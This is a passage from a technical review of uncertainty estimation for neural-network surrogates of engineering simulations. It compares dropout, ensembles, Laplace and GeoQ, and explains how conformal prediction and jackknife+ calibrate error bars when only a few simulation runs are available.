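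On the bumper beam, it is unclear which test designs were inside the range. Chavare states that the thickness of one steel part varied between 1.4 and 2.6 mm, but three of the five test designs have printed thicknesses of 2.62 to 2.79 mm. Either the range or the printed thicknesses may be wrong. If both are correct, the ensemble's band was on average about 3.5 times as wide outside the range as inside it, though still too narrow, while dropout's band was slightly narrower outside than inside.

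Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, try to measure how error grows with distance instead of relying on a network's spread. If neither the true function nor the surrogate can change faster than a known rate, the error $E$ at a new input $x$ satisfies

$$E(x) \le E(x_0) + (L_F + L_{\hat F})\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert,$$

where $x_0$ is an input with a known error, and $L_F$ and $L_{\hat F}$ are the largest rates of change of the true function and the surrogate. With both rates at 40 mm per unit and a distance of 0.3, the error can be at most 24 mm larger than at $x_0$. The bound is usually far too cautious because it assumes the worst rates everywhere.

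GeoQ replaces the worst-case term with one learned from data:

1. Average the surrogate's errors at the nearest inputs where the true output is known.
2. Divide the data into groups that lie apart from each other. Leave out one group at a time, train a temporary surrogate on the rest, and measure how much larger its errors are on the missing group.
3. Learn a high quantile of this increase from the distances and directions to the nearest known inputs.
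4. Add the learned increase to the average from the first step.

A separate score flags new designs that are further from the data than any case the method was trained on. This approach is attractive for surrogates because it tests the gaps directly. But a team with 50 runs would have only about 50 examples for learning the increase, and every temporary surrogate would be trained on fewer runs than the final one.

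### Unequal tuning

Some rankings reflect how much effort went into each method. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five methods on a surrogate for the molecular part of a flow simulation. They measured whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but not whether the uncertainty bands contained the true values. The unfamiliar inputs came from a distant region of the same flow, a simpler flow between two plates, and random numbers.

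The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Evidential learning trains a single network to output the parameters of a distribution over its own prediction and noise.

| Method | Distant region | Flow between plates | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
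| Evidential learning | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

Ebert and colleagues compared how well the methods separate familiar from unfamiliar data, but they tuned only the Gaussian process for that task. They set the dropout rate to 0.001 because higher rates made the predictions less accurate, and they applied Laplace to at most 30 weights of the last layer to keep it fast. They acknowledge that both choices probably limited those methods.

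Laplace's score of 0.004 (about 0.04 in the paper's text) means that it almost always gave lower uncertainty for the flow between plates than for familiar data. This could be a complete failure, or the low uncertainty could be correct, since the flow has a simple, steady velocity profile and may be easy to predict. In that case, high uncertainty would be a false alarm. Ebert and colleagues note that the Gaussian process can flag such predictable flows as unfamiliar. Without the prediction errors, a test of unfamiliarity can't show whether Laplace's low uncertainty was justified.

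Engineering comparisons generally test the weakest form of Laplace. Hinds and colleagues restricted it to the last layer, ignored correlations between weights, and fixed the prior precision at 1. Judging by the dimensions of their network, the last layer has 189 of about 26,000 weights. Song and colleagues consider the full version too computationally demanding for large neural operators and describe the last-layer version as the common simplification. These results therefore provide little evidence about full linearised Laplace, which is feasible to compute for a surrogate with one output and 50 runs.

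Researchers who propose a method also tend to choose comparisons that suit it. In a table, Nguyen and colleagues rate GeoQ and Gaussian processes as strong at detecting unfamiliar inputs, deep ensembles as moderate and Bayesian neural networks as weak to moderate. The ratings describe typical implementations, and variants can differ. In the tests by Ebert and colleagues, for example, the ensemble detected two of the three kinds of unfamiliar input perfectly.

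### Which findings hold across studies?

The most consistent finding is that estimated uncertainty grows too little when test cases move away from the training data. This holds for dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes on car shapes, for dropout and Gaussian processes on wings, and for dropout and ensembles on the turbulence formula. Even within the training range, difficult cases may not get wider uncertainty bands. In the car body study, dropout errors were 1.8 times as large on two of the seven test crashes as on the other five, but the bands for those two were 11% narrower.

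There is also fairly good evidence that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than dropout does. On the estate-like cars, the ensemble gave an unfamiliar case higher uncertainty than a familiar one 88% of the time, compared with 65% for dropout. Hinds and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty the most informative on 253 spectra from Mars, but nobody can check its coverage because the true composition of those rocks is mostly unknown.

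This advantage has limits. On a body style only slightly different from the training cars, every method was close to guessing. When Ebert and colleagues added the part of the surrogate that predicts changes over time, the ensemble's scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.72. They had trained every copy of that part with the same copy of the first part, so the ensemble contained mismatched pairs, which probably made its disagreement less meaningful.

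Raw ensemble bands were far too narrow in both NVIDIA-based studies, but with full training data, the turbulence ensemble's spread was about right on average. Dropout bands were not consistently too narrow or too wide. Dropout's typical error was 4.3 predicted standard deviations on car aerodynamics but only 1.2 on wings within the training range, although Tangsali and colleagues used learned dropout rates both times. The better calibration on wings came with worse predictions, as the dropout network had an error of 18%, against 8% for an ordinary network.

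Accuracy comparisons vary too. The ensemble had about two thirds of dropout's error on the bumper beam and about half on the turbulence formula with full data, but their errors were almost equal on car aerodynamics.

Of these datasets, only the two crash problems and the Mars spectra had fewer than 400 independent training cases. None of the three was used to compare dropout, Laplace and an ensemble. An engineer with 50 runs therefore can't rely on the engineering studies to rank the three methods.

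## Can the error bars be repaired when there is little data to calibrate on?

An engineer who can't tell in advance which method to trust can still use simulations the network has not seen to check and correct a surrogate's error bars. This correction can give any method, even dropout, the right coverage on average. With 50 runs, however, each run used for the correction can't be used for training, and a correction based on ten or twenty runs is itself uncertain.

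### One factor for every band

The simplest repair multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. If errors are Gaussian, the most likely factor given $n$ held-out runs is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

If errors are typically three predicted standard deviations, the scale factor $s$ is 3 and every band becomes three times as wide. With $n$ calibration runs, the estimate of $s$ has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 22% for ten runs and 16% for twenty. The comparisons of NOMU and the seepage surrogates used this kind of rescaling.

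Multiplying all the error bars by a single factor corrects their average size but leaves their relative sizes unchanged. In a case like the one in the first section, typical errors are 0.1 near the training runs and 1.0 in a gap that holds 10% of designs. If a method gives a standard deviation of 0.05 everywhere, calibrating on plenty of held-out runs gives a factor of about 6.6, which raises the standard deviation to 0.33. That is more than three times too large near the training runs and three times too small in the gap. With only ten held-out runs, there is a 35% chance that none lies in the gap. The factor is then about 2, and the standard deviation in the gap is still ten times too small.

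### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that choose the factor without assuming Gaussian errors. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, for builders of surrogates:

1. Set aside $n$ runs at random for calibration and train the surrogate on the rest.
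2. Give each calibration run a score. The score can be the absolute error $|y_i-\mu_i|$, or that error divided by the method's own standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
3. For a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. At a new design, use the band $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$, or $\mu(x)\pm q$ if the scores were plain errors.

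With 19 calibration runs and a 90% target, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 3.1, every band extends 3.1 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

The method assumes that the calibration runs and the new design are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This holds for random draws from one distribution. The new design's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. If ties have zero probability, average coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

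This argument assumes nothing about the network, the prior or the noise, and it holds even when the surrogate can't represent the true function. In the earlier example of a flat line fitted to the parabola $y = x^2$, a large calibration set gives a 90% band with a half-width of about 0.48. The band covers the parabola at the intended 90% of inputs but misses it at every input in the outer tenth of the range.

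### What is left of dropout and Laplace

Once a conformal factor sets the overall width, the original method only determines where the band is wider or narrower. Doubling every $\sigma$ halves every score, which halves the conformal factor too, so the final band stays the same. For dropout on the last layer, changing the rate at prediction time has no effect on the final band, because with fixed weights it only rescales the standard deviation. If dropout gives the same $\sigma$ everywhere, the result is the constant-width band that calibrating on the unscaled errors would have given, and the repeated passes through the network do not improve it.

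For linearised Laplace, multiplying the noise variance and the prior variance by the same number has no effect either, but their ratio still matters. In the earlier model with one run at $(1,0)$ and noise of 0.1, a prior standard deviation of 1 makes the standard deviation at $(0,1)$ ten times that at the run, while a prior standard deviation of 0.1 makes it only 1.4 times as large. A single conformal factor can't correct a wrong ratio. An engineer who picks the ratio that gives the narrowest band on the calibration runs also loses the guarantee, because the band's shape then depends on those runs. Choosing the size of a subspace by its coverage has the same drawback.

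Error bars whose width varies wrongly between inputs can do more harm than bars of constant width. With nine calibration runs and a 90% target, $q$ is the largest score. If the method's standard deviation is far too small at one run, an error there that may be quite ordinary in millimetres can equal 30 standard deviations. Every band then extends 30 standard deviations on each side, even if the other eight errors were all below two.

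Evidence is mixed on whether dropout and ensembles give larger uncertainties where errors are larger. *ConfEviSurrogate* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed evidential network with dropout and ensembles of five, as surrogates for three simulation models that each output a three-dimensional field. Within a field, the correlation between dropout's uncertainty and the size of the error was 0.43 for an ocean model, 0.13 for a cosmology model and 0.12 for a fluid model. For the ensemble it was 0.11 or less. Across whole simulation runs of the cosmology model, dropout's correlation reached 0.70, but the ensemble's was −0.39, so its uncertainty tended to be lower on the runs it predicted worse. Dividing scores by that ensemble's standard deviation would tend to make the bands narrower on those runs. The evidential network had higher correlations than dropout or the ensemble, both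 within fields and across runs, on all three models.

### Nine runs, twenty runs, a hundred runs

The band is finite only if the rank $k$ is at most $n$, which requires $n \ge (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or nine runs for a 90% band and 19 for a 95% band. With eight runs, the only band guaranteed to reach 90% coverage is infinitely wide.

Nine runs are enough for the guarantee, but the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, and the team has only one. For continuous scores, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the coverage $C$ of a particular band follows a beta distribution:

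$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n-k+1).$$

With nine runs, coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, so the chance that it is below 80% is $0.8^9$, or 13%. The table applies the formula to a 90% target.

| Calibration runs | Score used | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 7% |
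| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |

Even with 100 runs, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that about 46% of bands cover less than 90%, and about 10% cover less than 86%. They therefore propose a guarantee in which the user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method takes the smallest score for which the beta distribution meets both. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, 100 calibration runs require the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. If errors are Gaussian, as in their example, this makes the band about 20% wider with 100 runs, but only about 5% wider with 1,000.

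Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe this guarantee as useful whatever the size of the dataset, but it too needs a minimum number of calibration runs. With $n$ runs, even a band built from the largest score has probability $C_{\min}^{\,n}$ of covering less than $C_{\min}$. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 runs, and guaranteeing 95% coverage takes 59, more than the crash team's whole budget. At that confidence, the team can guarantee at most 86% coverage with 20 runs and 72% with nine. When the bands are too wide to use, the paper suggests lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence. The user then at least knows what coverage a small calibration set can guarantee, which the 90% average doesn't show.

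### Using every run twice

If the crash team calibrates on 20 of its 50 runs, the network trains on only 30, so its errors grow and the calibrated band widens. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on surrogates that predict the drag of cars in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*. Training on 320 cars instead of 400, a 20% cut, raised the root-mean-square error by 15%. Going from 50 runs to 30 is a 40% cut.

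Cross-validation avoids the loss by using each run for both training and calibration. Its simplest form, the jackknife, trains one network on all $n$ runs and $n$ more that each leave out one run. The errors on the left-out runs, $R_i$, then set the width of a band around the full network's prediction. This usually works, but it has no general guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the full network was trained on one more run than the networks that produced the errors, so its error at a new design isn't quite comparable with theirs.

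Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, restore the symmetry by using the leave-one-out networks at the new design too. If $\mu_{-i}(x)$ is the prediction of the network trained without run $i$, the band extends from a low quantile of $\mu_{-i}(x)-R_i$ to a high quantile of $\mu_{-i}(x)+R_i$. With nine runs, a 90% target and left-out errors $R_i$ of 5 mm each, the band goes from the smallest prediction minus 5 mm to the largest plus 5 mm. If the nine predictions range from 179 to 181 mm, the band is 174 to 186 mm. In a gap in the data where they range from 160 to 200 mm, it is 155 to 205 mm. The jackknife+ band therefore widens wherever removing a single run changes the prediction, and computing it doesn't require dropout or Laplace.

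Jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee. Barber and colleagues prove that it covers at least $1-2\alpha$ on average, or 80% for a nominal 90% band, and give examples showing that the factor of two cannot be removed without further assumptions. In such extreme cases, the plain jackknife can have zero coverage. In practice both methods usually come close to $1-\alpha$, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that theory supports this when the training procedure is stable, meaning that leaving out one run barely changes the predictions. A network trained on 50 runs in five dimensions may not be stable, particularly in the gaps between runs. A team that needs a guaranteed 90% can use a nominal 95% band. Barber and colleagues also describe a more conservative version that guarantees the full $1-\alpha$, but find its bands generally too wide.

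Jackknife+ requires 50 trainings for 50 runs. Dropout training took 2.6 hours on the bumper beam, so 50 trainings of that length would take more than five days, though a small network with one output trains far faster. A version called CV+ leaves out groups of runs instead of single runs. For 50 runs and a nominal 90% band, the bounds from Barber and colleagues give a worst-case coverage of 73% with ten groups and 65% with five, but CV+ also typically covers close to the target. Its bands tend to be slightly wider than those of jackknife+ because each network trains on fewer runs.

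### Before and after on real simulators

Jia and colleagues give the clearest figures for coverage and width before and after calibration. Their network predicts a 90% band for drag directly, and the conformal step moves the lower and upper edges outwards by separate amounts. They calibrated it in two ways. The first held out 80 of the 400 training cars, and the second pooled the errors from five such splits and applied them to a final network trained on all 400. The table shows the results on 50 test cars, with widths in thousandths of the drag coefficient.

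| Calibration | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cars | 82.4% | 88.4% | 18.7 | 21.2 |
| Pooled splits | 84.0% | 94.0% | 18.1 | 22.7 |

With 50 test cars, a correct 90% band has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so both calibrated results are consistent with the target. The pooled method isn't CV+ and has no guarantee of its own, because the errors come from different networks than the final one. The final network is more accurate than those networks, so its band may be slightly too wide. Jia and colleagues also compute a score that adds the band's width to 20 times the distance by which it misses. Calibration improved this score from 32.4 to 31.1 with held-out cars, but worsened it slightly with pooling, from 26.2 to 26.8. Calibration with pooling raised coverage by ten points, but the extra width roughly cancelled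 the benefit.

They also tested stability by repeatedly calibrating on 200 random cars and checking coverage on 200 others. The standard deviation of coverage was 10.4 points with separate splits and 3.1 with pooled errors. The expected value is about 3.0, based on the beta distribution and the sampling error of 200 test cars. Pooling was therefore about as stable as is theoretically possible with 200 calibration cars, and something besides the size of the calibration set must have made the separate splits unstable.

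For fields such as surface pressure, what counts as one calibration point matters as much as the number of simulations. Jia and colleagues compared three options for pressure, again with a 90% target. Widths are in thousandths.

| Calibration for pressure, held-out cars | Points covered | Average width | Cars with under 90% of points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 90.3% | 50.4 | 19 of 50 |
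| Scaled by predicted error, all points pooled | 90.1% | 45.8 | 19 of 50 |
| Scaled by predicted error, one score per car | 92.7% | 51.9 | 4 of 50 |

Scaling by a learned estimate of the local error made the band 9% narrower than a constant band at the same coverage. With pooled splits the reduction was 23%, but part of it came from the constant band being too wide, since it covered 92.9% of points. Pooling all the surface points gives the right overall coverage but leaves many cars poorly covered. The third option scores each car by the 90th percentile of its scaled errors and then calibrates across cars, so about 90% of cars should have at least 90% of their points inside the band. Out of 50 cars, five would be expected to miss that target, and four did. Because this method uses one score per car, a calibration set of nine cars supplies only nine scores.

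Duan and colleagues found that calibration can narrow bands as well as widen them. The coverage of their evidential surrogates' raw bands differed from the nominal level, mostly at lower levels of confidence. After calibration, coverage followed the nominal level closely and the bands were noticeably narrower. On the cosmology model, which had 128 training simulations, 50 calibration simulations worked almost as well as 200. But each of the 16.8 million points in the field had its own correction, and averaging coverage over all of them can hide large errors at individual points. With 50 calibration simulations, the coverage at a single point has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The procedure as printed also calibrates each edge of the band at level $1-\alpha$, which guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ coverage for the whole band.

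Duan and colleagues had only 90 simulations from the ocean model, 70 for training and 20 for testing. They judged that too few to set any aside for calibration, so they reported the uncalibrated bands. Of their three cases, this one is the closest to a surrogate trained on little data.

### A separate correction for each region

If one factor can't fix the shape, a separate factor can be fitted in each region of the input space, but each region then needs at least nine calibration runs of its own for a 90% band. Splitting each of the crash team's five inputs in half gives 32 regions, which need at least 288 calibration runs. Even then, coverage would vary from region to region as it does in the first row of the beta table.

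In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) looked for a less demanding method, using surrogates for particle-collision calculations at the Large Hadron Collider. With a coverage target of 68%, their network's raw bands were much too wide for common, low-energy collisions and too narrow for rare, high-energy ones. Ordinary conformal calibration, even with scores divided by the network's standard deviation, corrected the average coverage by shrinking every band. This improved the bands for common collisions but worsened the overconfidence for rare ones. In engineering, a repair dominated by well-sampled designs can likewise make the error bars less reliable for the unusual designs that most need them.

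The FALCON method runs new simulations in ten regions along the energy axis and finds the scaling factor required in each. It interpolates between these factors, divides every score by the interpolated value, and applies an ordinary conformal step to restore the average coverage guarantee. Coverage stayed close to 68% over nearly the whole energy range, until the data became too sparse to measure it.

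FALCON used 100 fresh simulations in each of ten regions and 5,000 more for the final step. Local coverage fluctuated when each region had only ten simulations, and average coverage fluctuated when the final step had only 50. The regions divided only one input. When Dubey and colleagues divided two, the results got worse, because the underlying network already handled the second input and the extra interpolation added noise. The approach suits a simulator that can be run thousands of times. A team with 50 runs would have half the simulations that FALCON used in a single region.

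### Errors that enter after calibration

Engineers often feed a surrogate's outputs into a further calculation. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, studied how this step affects conformal bands. Their surrogates were Gaussian processes that predict the energy of silicon crystals and the forces on the atoms, but conformal calibration is the same for a neural network. With 200 crystals for training, 120 for calibration and 80 for testing, the bands for energies and forces reached their target coverage.

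Bands that each cover their own output 90% of the time may still rarely cover all the outputs together. One fix is to divide the allowed error rate among the outputs. For 24 energies and a joint target of 90%, each band must cover its energy 99.6% of the time, which takes at least 239 calibration crystals. Fisher and colleagues had 100 in their 24-energy test, and the coverage from this correction stopped rising as they raised the target. Their preferred method gives each crystal or group of crystals one score, using the correlations that the Gaussian process predicts. It generally gave smaller regions than dividing the error rate did, at similar coverage.

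Fisher and colleagues then used the 24 energies to calculate silicon's stiffness. Coverage of the three independent stiffness constants met the target, but it fell below the target in some variants, such as a larger crystal or a smaller step in the numerical derivative. The calibration had measured only the surrogate's errors in energy, and the later steps added further approximations. The 24 test structures were slightly deformed copies of one crystal, whereas each calibration group contained 24 crystals picked at random, so the test and calibration groups were not exchangeable. In their tests on artificial data, a mismatch of this kind made the regions too large. Fisher and colleagues think the errors partly offset each other, so good coverage in one such calculation is weak evidence of good coverage in the next.

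### When the new design isn't a random draw

Conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage at a particular input without further assumptions, so a calibrated 90% band may still miss the true value for every design in a gap in the data.

Even the average guarantee no longer holds outside the range of the calibration runs. On the estate-like cars described earlier, an ensemble's pressure errors grew by about a fifth relative to its standard deviation. If the errors were Gaussian, a band calibrated to 90% on the familiar cars would cover about 82% on the new ones. Conformal methods exist for inputs whose distribution changes, and Fisher and colleagues recommend them for future work, but methods that reweight the calibration runs still need some runs in the new region.

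An optimiser breaks exchangeability even when every candidate lies inside the training range, because it tends to choose designs whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose 100 candidate designs all have a true intrusion of 180 mm, and the surrogate's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A correct 90% band is then ±8.2 mm. The optimiser picks the design with the lowest prediction, which averages about 167 mm. The band around that prediction contains the true value less than 1% of the time. Simulating the chosen design reveals the error, but adding the result to the calibration set doesn't restore the guarantee for the next choice, because the optimiser selects that design in the same way.
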